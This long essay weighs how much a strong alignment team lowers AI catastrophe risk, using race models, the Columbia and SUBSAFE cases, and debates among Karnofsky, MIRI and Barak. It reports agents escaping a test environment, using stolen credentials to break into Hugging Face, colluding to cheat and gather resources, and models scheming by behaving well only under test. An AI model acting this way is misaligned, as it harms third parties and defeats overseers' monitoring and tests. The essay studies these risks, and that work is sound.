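Even a perfectly accurate test score does not measure the probability of catastrophe. The 3.1% for Mythos 5.2 is the share of scenarios in which the model used outside credentials or files, in an environment that Anthropic had deliberately weakened. To estimate the risk of catastrophe from that figure, we would need to know how often a model in real use gets such an opportunity, what it would do next, and whether anyone would stop it.

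If a model misbehaves with probability p on each of n independent occasions, the chance that it does so at least once is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Even if p is small, this chance approaches 1 as n grows.

| Opportunities | Chance of at least one bad act if p = 39% | If p = 3.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 3% |
| 10 | 99% | 27% |
| 100 | Over 99.9% | 96% |

Hardly any such bad acts are serious enough to cause a disaster on their own, so reducing their rate from 39% to 3.1% can make a large difference. If a model has 1,000 opportunities to act badly, and each bad act has a one-in-a-million chance of leading to catastrophe, the risk is about 0.039% at the higher rate and 0.0031% at the lower one, an almost thirteenfold reduction. The same improvement would barely matter if a single bad act were enough for disaster and the model had a hundred opportunities. The numbers of opportunities and the one-in-a-million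 chance are invented, and no test of current models measures the real values.

The calculation also assumes that the acts in the test and the acts that might end in catastrophe have the same cause. Most of the recorded misbehaviour looks like overeagerness. As with Opus 5, the rule-breaking that Anthropic caught when it monitored Mythos 5.1 within the company was rare and aimed at completing users' tasks, and there was no sign of long-term deception or deliberate sandbagging. Training that makes a model less overeager may do nothing about scheming, because a scheming model has good reason not to use the outside credentials while it suspects a test.

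Suppose there is a 5% chance that a new model is scheming, that a scheming model always resists the temptation in a test, and that any other model resists it 96.9% of the time. If the model resists once, the chance that it is scheming rises to about 5.2%. Passing this kind of test is therefore very slight evidence that a model is scheming, although it is also evidence that the model is not careless.

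Anthropic's ratings don't follow its test scores closely either. The rating stayed at "low" for Opus 5.5, even though it did much better than Mythos 5 in the sandbox. That is reasonable, because the rating also has to reflect what more capable models could do, how people use them and how much Anthropic trusts its tests. Kutasov and colleagues, writing in May 2026, think a tendency to blackmail would not yet be catastrophic given models' abilities at the time. They also accept that their audits can't rule out situations in which Opus 4.5, which scored 0% on the blackmail tests, would choose to take catastrophic action.

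## Can company decisions or rival developers cancel a team's work?

An alignment team can do excellent work and still do little to reduce the risk of catastrophe. Company leaders may ignore the team's findings, or treat a safer model as a reason to move faster. The team's research may also make models more capable, and a less careful rival may build a dangerous system first.

### Warnings before the Hugging Face break-in

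The best evidence on whether leaders listen comes from OpenAI. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that in July 2026, the company's agents escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents were looking for information they needed for a task.

OpenAI had several chances to prevent this. In late May, one of its teams noticed that models under test were reaching the open internet, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network. The on-call staff decided the test could continue (Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026)).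 OpenAI didn't find out about the break-in until a week after it happened (Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026)).

Staff had also warned OpenAI's executives. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter to the company from twenty Democrats in the US House of Representatives. Citing The New York Times, they wrote that two employees had complained months earlier about poor monitoring of the newest models during tests. Executives reportedly answered that testing had to be quick to keep releases on schedule. This account is third-hand, but it fits what four people familiar with OpenAI's training told Reuters. They said models under evaluation ran on a separate system, which the company did not monitor by default (The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control*).

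The company could have avoided much of this without new research. It had a tool good enough to raise the June alert, and monitoring the tests would mostly have meant extending methods it already understood. OpenAI later replayed the incident with its new monitors, and they flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. The replay probably overstates how well they work, since their builders knew what kind of attack to look for. But with OpenAI's new 30-minute target for alerts, even a much shorter warning would have been useful.

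Leaders were not responsible for every mistake. As far as the public record shows, the on-call staff misjudged the June alert themselves, and more authority would not have helped them because they thought there was nothing to stop. Alignment researchers could also have found a fault in OpenAI's training, which had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their own environment. A strong team would have needed the skill to recognise the danger in June and enough authority to get the tests monitored months earlier.

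### The dismissal of three safety researchers

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the break-in. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the independent evaluator that OpenAI had asked to audit the incident. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

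OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information and broken the trust its work requires. It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, including several clear policy violations, and denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out. It has not published the details. OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had turned on disappearing messages in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) adds that the company suspected them of leaking model designs to an outside expert.

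The researchers deny sharing confidential information outside the company. Korbak, Wang and Balesni give their own account of each case in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. Korbak says OpenAI told him verbally that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to ensure that AI models can still be monitored. He says he removed sensitive details from what he shared, and that board members and senior executives knew about the work. Wang had permission to use an executive's email account for recruiting and had asked IT to remove her access when she no longer needed it. She later opened a sensitive message by accident and says she reported it within minutes.

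Outsiders can't tell who is right, and both accounts could be partly true. Korbak and colleagues write that OpenAI was still developing its policies for the investigation while it was under way, so a researcher could have broken a rule in good faith. A company also has legitimate reasons to punish leaks of model designs.

Either way, OpenAI lost two of the people who had investigated the break-in, and the remaining staff may be less willing to consult outsiders. The three researchers say their former colleagues are now afraid to speak. They are not neutral witnesses, but Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, had already described a "chilling effect" on those trying to publish research about the risks (Fortune (2024)). In August 2026, OpenAI also dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave its duties to other groups (OECD's *OpenAI Disbands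 AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026)).

One of the researchers' fears, that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR, has not come true so far. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR and three other outside groups would work inside the company and publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

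Anthropic's recent decisions are more encouraging. In the November essay announcing its six-week training delay, Amodei also said the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve, which could cost it a lot of revenue. However, the filters guard mainly against dangerous users, so we can't infer from the pause whether Anthropic would give up the same revenue over an ambiguous sign of misalignment. Anthropic can also still use the models internally, and it can lift the pause because it imposed the pause on itself.

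The financial pressure on both companies is growing. According to *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026), they are preparing to go public at valuations of several trillion dollars, which they can justify only by offering better and better models.

### Spending the extra safety on speed

Even leaders who listen to the team may offset some of its work by taking more risk. A company that trusts its safeguards may put more of its compute into capability research, just as a driver with better brakes may drive faster.

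Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates the size of this effect with a model of three competing companies. The model covers what Gan calls the takeoff period, from when AI can automate machine learning engineering until it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses how much of its compute to spend on capability research, while safety research builds up knowledge that lowers the risk in every later month. At full speed, the period lasts 18 months and ends in catastrophe 75% of the time. Gan takes both figures from a worked example by the AI Futures Project and treats them as a scenario rather than an estimate.

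Gan then makes safety research 25% more productive. If the companies kept to their old speed, the risk would fall from 75% to 63%. But delay now does less to reduce the danger, so they raise capability research from 50% of their compute to 61%, and the risk falls only to 66%. Their speeding up cancels about a quarter of the gain. For productivity increases up to a doubling, it cancels between 26% and 34%.

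In this model, most of a team's work therefore survives. Real companies could do worse because, unlike Gan's, they don't know exactly how dangerous their AI models are. Leaders who overestimate their team's success might speed up more than that success justifies and end up with a higher risk than before. A flawed test could easily lead them to make this mistake, as it might have at Google if the company had counted only the shortcuts its model admitted to.

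### When safety research speeds up capability

A team's work can also speed up its own company directly, as reinforcement learning from human feedback did by making language models useful products. A companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), finds that such spillovers make it harder for a regulator to commit in advance to a fixed split of compute.

Gan's race model gives a rough idea of how costly a spillover is. It adds up the hazard over the takeoff period to get a cumulative hazard H, which determines the probability of catastrophe:

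P(catastrophe) = 1 − e^(−H)

A probability of 75% corresponds to H = 1.39. At the companies' racing speed, shortening takeoff by a month adds about 0.083 to H. If a new alignment method sped up the whole industry by a month and did nothing else, the risk would rise from 75% to about 77%. The method would have to cut the hazard by about 6% to offset this. Gan also runs the model with a starting risk of 25%. A month then adds only 0.017 to H, but the method would still have to cut the hazard by about 6% because the starting hazard is also smaller.

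A technique that halves the hazard is therefore worth using even if it causes a delay of a few months, but a minor improvement may not be. These figures depend on safety research continuing during the delay. In Gan's model, if nobody learned anything about safety in that time, the delay would only prolong the danger.

### If a rival gets there first

Even a company that does everything right may not be the one that builds the dangerous system. If only the first such system matters, the risk to the world is:

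World risk = q × own risk + (1 − q) × rivals' risk

If a company has a 30% chance of being the first to build AI powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, and its alignment team cuts the risk from that company's AI from 40% to 20%, the world's risk falls by only 0.3 × 20 = 6 percentage points. It falls by more only if other companies adopt the team's methods.

| What else happens (all companies start at 40%) | World risk afterwards | Reduction |
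|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 34% | 6 points |
| Rivals adopt some of the methods and fall to 30% | 27% | 13 points |
| Rivals adopt all of them and fall to 20% | 20% | 20 points |
| Rivals adopt nothing, and safety work cuts the company's chance of being first to 20% | 36% | 4 points |

With full adoption, 14 of the 20 points come from other companies. A team in this position should put a good deal of effort into making its methods easy for them to copy, even if that doesn't help with its own next release.

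The last row is more worrying if the rivals are careless. If their risk were 60%, the world's risk would start at 54%, and the strong team would lower it to 48% if its company kept its 30% chance of being first. If the safety work halved that chance to 15%, the whole benefit would disappear. This is the usual argument for a careful company to stay at the front, but it is also a convenient justification for a company that wants to race anyway.

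The formula ignores danger from systems that come second or third. Gan assumes instead that a catastrophe can start at any of the three companies, so their hazards add up. If one company made its models perfectly safe and the others carried on as before, H would fall by a third, from 1.39 to 0.92, and the risk would fall from 75% to about 60%. The team's work still matters in this version, but even a perfect team can't remove the danger from the other two companies.

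### Why companies race

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) uses an economic model to study what makes companies neglect safety in such a race. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed raises its chance of being the first to build AGI, meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Spending on safety lowers the risk of "doom" but slows the firm down. The model assumes that being first is enormously valuable and that unsafe AGI could be catastrophic for everyone.

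The main result of University of Chicago Harris School (2026) is that more firms make the race to AGI more dangerous. If a fixed pool of resources is split among more competitors, each puts a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster. When the number of firms passes a critical level, they race even though each expects AGI to harm it more than help it. A firm that dropped out would still suffer from a catastrophe caused by a rival, so it may as well try to win.

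Giving companies more resources can therefore increase the risk, even when the aim is to reduce it. Extra resources per firm always bring AGI closer. With few competitors, firms may spend enough of the extra on safety to lower the risk, but above the critical number of competitors, extra resources raise it. For instance, a company could accept a grant for its alignment team and move its own money from safety to speeding up development.

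In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, firms choose only once, whereas real companies watch each other and react. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models firms that respond to their rivals' progress but see new capabilities only after a delay. A little experimental evidence suggests that such reactions matter. In the simplified race game of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players were more likely to choose the unsafe option if their rival had just done so.

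The model also treats safety as something that takes resources a firm could have spent on speed. That describes a team's budget better than its skill. A skilled team might find a safeguard that takes almost no resources, and competition would then give the company little reason to refuse it.

Gan explains why a company would reject a delay that would benefit the whole industry. With three companies, each bears only a third of the danger its own speed creates but keeps all the commercial benefit of arriving sooner. A one-year lead over two equal rivals raises a company's chance of winning the main prize from 33% to 55%. A racing company would therefore accept another month of delay only if the delay lowered H by at least 0.083, while the three companies acting together would accept it for a reduction of 0.0025.

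The models differ on how rivals respond when one company slows down. In the Chicago model, a credible commitment to caution should lead competitors to slow down too. In Gan's, the response depends on the size of the prize, and with his main numbers rivals don't react at all to a small slowdown. If one company almost stops capability research, the others cut theirs from 50% of compute to 35%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. If all three companies almost stopped, the risk would fall to 6%. In Gan's model, then, an alignment team that persuades only its own company to almost stop would reduce the risk by about a quarter as much as an industry-wide rule would.

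Rules that cover safety but not speed fall somewhere in between. In September 2026, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that commits them to safety controls and outside audits but doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. In Gan's model, raising every company's safety compute from 5% to 25% would lower the risk from 75% to 54%, even though the companies would race faster.

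### Should safety-minded staff leave?

On 8 October 2026, the day the three dismissed researchers published their letter, the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio published a post titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. Kokotajlo has told Axios that people who make models more powerful "are doing something wrong".

A researcher has a reasonable case for leaving if managers ignore the team's findings or use its work to justify going faster. They can also reach more companies from outside. In the earlier example, the company has a 30% chance of being first, so an employee who lowers the risk there by one point lowers the world's risk by 0.3 points. An outsider could match this with a method that lowers the risk at each company by only 0.3 points, if every company adopts it. But the method has no effect if no company adopts it, and companies may be slow to adopt a method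 that no one inside is pushing for.

Shlegeris's advice to stay if the company has very few safety staff assumes that the first few careful people matter most. If he is right, Bengio's advice would do the most damage at a careless company with ten concerned people, and much less at Anthropic, which has many. Korbak and colleagues had more reason than most to recommend leaving, yet they urged their former colleagues to keep holding OpenAI to its mission and described researchers inside the company as a front-line defence. Outside evaluators also depend on such people. For example, METR needed a technical contact at OpenAI to investigate the break-in.

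If enough people resigned together, they might force the company to slow down and might draw public attention, which one resignation can't do. But the people most worried about AI would probably leave first, and colleagues who worry less would then make the decisions.

The best guide to whether someone should stay on an alignment team is probably whether managers have ever changed a decision because of that person's work. Someone who can get a dangerous test monitored should usually stay. The argument for staying is much weaker for someone who has given several warnings without effect, although even that person may be useful in an emergency.

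### Safety authority at NASA and in the US Navy

Other industries have much longer experience with safety staff who lack power. On 1 February 2003, the space shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had struck its left wing during launch. Engineers suspected damage and made three requests for images of the wing in orbit, but managers did not pursue them.

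The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) concluded that NASA's organisation had contributed to the accident as much as the foam had. The shuttle's safety staff got their funding from the programme they were supposed to check. They attended the important meetings but said little, and the people whose decisions they were checking nearly always had more information. Engineers had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, when managers should have had to prove that it was safe. The Board judged that another shuttle could have rescued the crew, though with difficulty, if NASA had recognised the damage early, so listening to the engineers might have saved them.

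After the shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, NASA set up a safety office at headquarters, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the office had no direct authority over the shuttle programme's safety work. The Board therefore recommended an independent technical authority with its own funding and control over any exceptions to the technical requirements.

One of the Board's models was SUBSAFE, a US Navy programme that began after the submarine Thresher sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard. SUBSAFE covers only what a submarine needs to keep water out and to recover from flooding. Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan told a congressional committee in October 2003 that the manager responsible for cost and schedule may choose only among options that a separate technical authority considers acceptable, and that a third office checks that everyone has followed the rules. An alignment team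 with the technical authority's power could refuse to certify a model, and the chief executive could not then release it just because a rival was about to launch.

The Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, an average of one every three years. It has never lost a submarine with SUBSAFE certification, and its only loss since 1963 was the Scorpion, an uncertified submarine that sank in 1968 with 99 people aboard.

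That comparison exaggerates the programme's effect, because many of the earlier losses involved primitive boats. A fairer comparison starts at the end of the Second World War. The Navy lost three submarines in the 18 years from then until SUBSAFE began, and at that rate it would have lost about ten more by 2026. The difference is still large, but it can't all be attributed to independent safety authority, because SUBSAFE also brought better pipe joints, stricter inspections and improved systems for surfacing in an emergency. People also cite SUBSAFE because it worked, and a proper test would include programmes that had independent safety authority and failed anyway.

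Together, the two cases make it plausible that independent authority changes outcomes. NASA had capable engineers who noticed the problem, but nobody had both the power and the will to act on it. The Navy gave that power to people who didn't have to meet the schedule.

### Learning from a catastrophe that happens once

The Navy and NASA could both learn from disasters. The Navy created SUBSAFE because the Thresher sank, and Challenger left room for a second chance, although NASA didn't use it well. Nobody could reform an AI company's safety organisation after human extinction or a permanent loss of control.

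Waiting for a good safety record doesn't help much either, because even a risky organization can go years without a catastrophe. The shuttle flew 22 more missions after Columbia without losing a crew. But NASA had lost two crews in the first 113 flights, and at that rate it would have had about a 67% chance of completing the next 22 safely even if nothing had improved. Likewise, a company with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year has a 90% chance of avoiding one for a decade, and a company with a 2% chance each year has an 82% chance. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore be weak evidence of which company had the better alignment team.

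Submarines are also easier to inspect than AI models, because engineers understand how the sea presses on a hull. A misaligned model might behave well only while it is being tested, which a pipe joint can't do, so a certificate from an independent alignment team would provide less assurance than one from SUBSAFE, even if both teams had the same authority.

Near misses are the best substitute for repeated disasters, but organisations can draw the wrong lesson from them. Foam had come off on more than 80% of the shuttle missions for which NASA had usable images. Because the shuttles kept returning safely, managers came to treat the foam loss as a maintenance problem. OpenAI's staff had likewise seen models escape from their test environments before July 2026. One employee told TIME that the company always tried to patch the escapes, but that it was impossible to patch everything a creative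 AI could do.

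## How does the difficulty of alignment change the answer?

Near misses help an alignment team only if the lessons still hold for more powerful models. That depends on how hard alignment is, which nobody knows. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) distinguishes optimistic scenarios, where current techniques are enough, from intermediate ones that need a lot more work and pessimistic ones where alignment may be impossible. It gives no probabilities for them.

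A strong team probably makes the most difference when alignment is moderately difficult, because a rushed team will usually succeed if alignment is easy, and even a strong team will usually fail if it is nearly impossible. Anthropic staff have given this as a reason to work mainly on problems of medium difficulty, where good research might raise the chance of success from, say, 20% to 30%.

### An example with three levels of difficulty

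All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Difficulty of alignment | Risk with a rushed team | Risk with a strong team | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 5% | 2% | 3 points |
| Moderately hard | 50% | 15% | 35 points |
| Very hard | 95% | 90% | 5 points |

To find the overall effect, we multiply each reduction by the probability of that level of difficulty and add the results. Someone who gives the three levels probabilities of 30%, 40% and 30% gets 0.9 + 14 + 1.5 = 16.4 percentage points, 14 of which come from the middle level.

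| Probability of easy, moderately hard, very hard | Risk with a rushed team | Risk with a strong team | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30%, 40%, 30% | 50.0% | 33.6% | 16.4 points |
| 10%, 10%, 80% | 81.5% | 73.7% | 7.8 points |
| 80%, 10%, 10% | 18.5% | 12.1% | 6.4 points |

The pessimist in the second row thinks the danger is much greater than the optimist in the third row does, but they give similar estimates of how much a strong team lowers the risk (7.8 and 6.4 points). More than half of the optimist's 6.4 points come from the 10% chance that alignment is moderately hard. About half of the pessimist's 7.8 points come from the very hard case, so that half depends on the guess that a strong team lowers the risk there from 95% to 90%.

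That guess matters a lot. Suppose instead that a strong team multiplies the odds of avoiding catastrophe by four, whatever the difficulty. A risk of 5% then falls to about 1%, 50% to 20%, and 95% to 83%. The 50% case still improves the most, but the pessimist's total rises from 7.8 points to about 13. Much of the disagreement about alignment teams is about whether skill still helps when the problem is very hard.

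### Karnofsky's case for a fair chance

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in 2023 that humanity could avoid AI takeover without much growth in the alignment field, and put the chance of this at more than about 10%. He thinks it is plausible that aligning the first AI systems at about human level will be easy, but also that it will be extremely hard.

He is optimistic partly because of pretraining. A model that has read a vast amount of human writing may already understand well what a supervisor means by an instruction, and a fairly small amount of accurate feedback might then be enough to make it act on that understanding. Fooling the supervisor could also earn a high score, but this might be too hard for a model at about human level to do reliably when people run even basic audits. Developers could make it harder still, for instance by training AI monitors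 to argue that other AI systems are dangerous and having people check a random sample of the arguments in depth.

Someone else might still build a dangerous system. But by then, safe systems could be doing a lot of alignment research, or could help demonstrate the danger so clearly that governments act. Karnofsky points out that safety research doesn't have to keep up with capability research for long if it produces one decisive result.

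None of this makes alignment teams unnecessary. Karnofsky thinks every bit of alignment research improves the odds. He compares the likely response to AI risk to a bednet full of holes, which still keeps out some mosquitoes. He takes both the easy and the very hard cases seriously, so his view is closer to the first row of the table than to the last.

Some of the conditions he described have become worse. He worried about training that rewards a model for the outcome of a long task without checking the steps, because mistaken rewards can then teach deception. Companies did little of this training in early 2023. Pachocki (2026) recalls in *An Alien Mind* that in mid-2023 OpenAI saw the first results that made it confident it could scale up the training of reasoning models. OpenAI has since found that its training sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment.

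Karnofsky also said that he leaned heavily on conversations with Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Christiano now thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months, and wants a pause until alignment and security are in a much better state. The change in Christiano's view is mostly about speed, but Karnofsky's argument depends on having at least a few months in which AI systems at about human level can do safety work. Karnofsky also has a conflict of interest, which he disclosed in 2023, because his wife is Anthropic's president and owned equity in Anthropic and OpenAI.

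### The first attempt that counts

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would put nearly all the probability on the very hard case. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) points out that developers make models behave well by trial and error, which works as long as people survive the failures. MIRI expects some problems to appear only in AI capable of taking over, so developers would have to solve them on the first attempt.

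MIRI thinks testing can't remove this difficulty, because a model with a real chance to take over is in a different situation from a model without one. You can't learn whether someone would abuse great power by giving them power in a board game while they know you are watching. Even fairly unintelligent people can follow the obvious strategy of behaving well until a good opportunity comes along.

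MIRI also doubts that training gives a model the goals its developers want. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, but it gave us a taste for sweet and fatty food, which was a good guide to nutrition until junk food became common. A model may likewise learn goals that match its developers' only under conditions like those in training.

Even fairly simple engineering can go wrong in this way. In 1769, after others had spent decades improving steam pumps, Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built the first steam-powered vehicle. He reportedly left out brakes, which a pump doesn't need, and drove into a wall. He survived, and other people could learn from the mistake. MIRI thinks the equivalent mistake with superintelligence would kill everyone.

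MIRI doesn't expect even a well-funded crash programme to find a solution, largely for organisational reasons. Whoever set it up would have to pick the few experts who can recognise a fatal flaw out of a crowd of people with strong incentives to exaggerate the promise of their own ideas. Those experts would then need the power to reject every proposal, possibly for years, and MIRI thinks there are too few of them now. It therefore considers good judgement and authority scarcer than money, and doesn't think a company could simply hire a team that has them.

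This is the weakest part of the argument. MIRI supports it with the field's record, including the collapse of OpenAI's Superalignment team. But that team reportedly never got the computing power it was promised, so its failure is weak evidence of what a well-equipped team with real authority could do.

In *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares says a big reason for his pessimism is that almost nobody works on what he considers the central problems, such as how to aim a powerful AI system at any goal at all. He flatly denies that he is pessimistic because alignment is extraordinarily difficult on a purely technical level. If he is right, a strong team working on the same problems as today's teams might only lower the risk from 95% to 90%, while a team working on the central problems, with enough time, could lower it much further.

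### Do lessons from weaker models carry over?

Karnofsky's hopes and MIRI's fears both depend on whether methods that work on today's models will also work on models that could succeed at a takeover. *Alignment and distrust* (Reece, 2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, calling generalisation the fundamental challenge of alignment. As models become smarter, they meet situations less like those in their training, and they may not apply the values they learned.

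The computer scientist Boaz Barak, who works at OpenAI and Harvard but writes in a personal capacity, is fairly optimistic. In *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, Barak (2026) describes current models as having "bounded misalignment", meaning that when a model fails at a task, the failure is usually related to the task. The model might follow the letter of an instruction but not the spirit, or break a common-sense rule in pushing to finish the task. It does not pretend to do the task while secretly pursuing an unrelated goal. Developers can therefore use models to monitor one another and catch more failures by adding monitors, whereas extra monitors would be useless if they all colluded.

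Barak expects misalignment either to grow or to shrink as AI systems help build their successors, because staying exactly level would be a remarkable coincidence. He is optimistic that companies can make it shrink through execution and investment, without new discoveries. If so, the quality of the team could matter more than almost anything else. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that misalignment falls by 10% each generation with a strong team and grows by 10% with a rushed one. After ten generations, the rushed team's models would be more than seven times as misaligned as the strong team's.

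In an online debate with people closer to MIRI's position, Barak argued that there will be no single decisive test, because companies keep releasing models that are each a little more capable and a little more widely used than the last. For danger to stay hidden through all these releases, a model would have to develop a covert goal, care only about taking over, and wait for a later generation to do it. Barak expects misaligned AI to cause many visible harms, each worse than the last, well before it could cause extinction, though he adds that companies might still fail to act on them.

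One critic replied that models above some level of ability might reliably hide their scheming, while takeover might become possible only at a much higher level. Researchers could then study scheming only in models below the first level, which might differ in important ways from more able schemers, and their methods would have to keep working all the way up to the second. With a model just below the first level, a team might not be able to tell whether training had removed the scheming or made the model slightly better at hiding it. Barak agreed that scheming and collusion are among the hardest things to study, but he still expects useful insights from current models.

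This objection is stronger than one that depends on a sudden jump in capabilities. Soares has warned of such a "sharp left turn", in which a system's capabilities spread rapidly to new areas but its alignment does not. Barak doubts that an alignment method would work one day and fail completely after a short additional training run. But the models that matter could gradually become different from the models we can study, and a rushed team would be less likely to notice.

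The events of 2026 partly support each side. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026), a review of the year since the book of that title came out, describes large groups of OpenAI's agents that coordinated to cheat on tasks and to get resources and internet access. The agents debated, pressured one another and chose leaders. These details, most of which became public after Barak published his essay in July, weaken his assumption that models won't collude. But the agents were still pursuing their tasks, in a reckless way that people eventually noticed, which is roughly the kind of failure he predicts.

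Good behaviour is harder to interpret. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on stress-testing alignment, considers most current models pretty well aligned. He thinks companies are up to the job if it only involves training away faults that are easy to detect, but the title makes clear that he expects it to involve more. A commenter argued that we already have evidence about the difficult parts, because today's models show that intelligence doesn't always look like ruthless optimisation. That counts against MIRI's claim that solving long, complicated problems is essentially the same thing as pursuing a goal, but it counts for less if models become more single-minded as their tasks get longer, as MIRI expects.

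Experiments have found that alignment training carries over to some new situations but not others. It will probably also carry over only partly to much more capable models, which is a reason to keep a good deal of probability on the moderately hard case.

### What a halt would do for the team

MIRI wants the world to stop developing superintelligence until people know how to align it, which it thinks could take several generations of researchers. It wants governments to first build an "off switch" by tracking the relevant hardware, confining advanced AI work to a limited number of monitored sites, and agreeing in advance who can order a shutdown and how. MIRI doesn't think the United States and a few allies could do this alone, because any other country could still build a fatal system.

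People who want a pause disagree about what to do if it never comes. Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, supports working for a global pause but also wants a fallback in which the most safety-minded companies use up their lead on alignment research at the last moment. He says those companies would need the best alignment teams they can get. He thinks the rival strategy of stopping unilaterally and raising awareness, which he calls "SURA", damages the fallback. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, replies that reasonable versions of that strategy probably help both the pause and the fallback. Mowshowitz respects the view that alignment is "highly doomed" without a global pause but isn't fully convinced, and thinks alignment may turn out to be difficult but very doable.

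Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that a single company pause capability research and move its staff to alignment and product work. The company would resume training if other companies did not follow. Such a pause would directly strengthen the alignment team.

A long halt could also make the team more useful, because a problem that is very hard to solve in two years may be only moderately hard to solve in thirty. Suppose a halt moves half of the pessimist's 80% from "very hard" to "moderately hard". A strong team then lowers the risk by 19.8 points instead of 7.8. The halt lowers the risk from 81.5% to 63.5% if the team remains small and poorly equipped, and adding a strong team lowers it further, to 43.7%. On these numbers, anyone who wants a halt because alignment is hard should also want good people working on alignment during the halt.

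### Relying on society's defences

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, treat alignment as only one of many defences. They want societal resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, to become central. They expect AI to keep improving quickly but think people and organisations will limit how fast it changes society.

Their best argument is that highly capable models will probably remain widely available, so no alignment team can make all of them safe. Resilience works regardless of who built the model. Barak lists defences against biological attack, including detecting viruses early, developing vaccines quickly, improving protective equipment and screening orders for synthetic DNA. He has human attackers in mind, but the same measures would hinder a misaligned AI that tried to use a virus.

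Unlike a halt, resilience makes the alignment team matter less. If society's defences stopped half of all would-be catastrophes, the risks in the first row of the table would fall from 50% and 33.6% to 25% and 16.8%. The strong team would then reduce risk by 8.2 percentage points instead of 16.4, though risk would still be lowest with both the strong team and resilience.

Resilience probably wouldn't help equally at every level of AI ability. MIRI argues that a superintelligence could prepare many attacks at once and would need only one to succeed. Kapoor and Narayanan reject that picture. In their earlier essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, they compared AI to electricity and the internet and objected to treating it like a separate species. Resilience seems most valuable against systems that are dangerous but not overwhelmingly more capable than the people and machines defending against them.

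Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, looks beyond alignment for a different reason. He thinks the fundamental danger is the raw power that superintelligence will confer, including on people who want to do harm, and that much alignment work brings this power closer. Even a completely successful alignment team would not remove the danger of deliberate misuse.

### What would settle the dispute?

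A team could test how well its methods carry over by developing a method on one generation of models and applying it unchanged to the next few. A success rate that went from 99% to 98% and then 97% would suggest a slow decline that people could plan for, while a fall from 98% to 40% would support MIRI's view. The team could also deliberately make each new model misaligned and check whether tools built for weaker models still detect the problem.

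Karnofsky's view would gain support if more capable models proved easier to align, even in tests they did not recognise as tests, and if studies of their internals found no concealed aims. The most worrying discovery would be a model that had passed every behavioural test but was secretly checking each situation for a chance to misbehave decisively. Karnofsky thinks that even one convincing example would greatly strengthen the case for regulation.

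Continued good behaviour should reassure MIRI much less, because a capable scheming AI would behave well too. This makes MIRI's position hard to refute with ordinary tests, but MIRI does say that what is missing is a theory connecting how a superintelligence behaves in training with how it would behave once it had real power.

The resilience view would gain support if hospitals, banks and software companies kept containing AI incidents as models became more powerful, and if AI remained poor at open-ended research. Kapoor and colleagues report that in their first tests of such research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that frontier agents wrote. An incident that spread faster than any institution could respond would be evidence against the view.

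A strong team is better able to make most of these observations, and that may be its greatest value if alignment is very hard. Suppose that in the very hard case a strong team has a 20% chance of proving the danger so clearly that governments halt development in time, and a rushed team has none. The risk with a strong team in that case then falls from 90% to 72%. For the pessimist, the team's total effect rises from 7.8 percentage points to 22.2, which is larger than its effect for the person who thought alignment was probably moderately hard.

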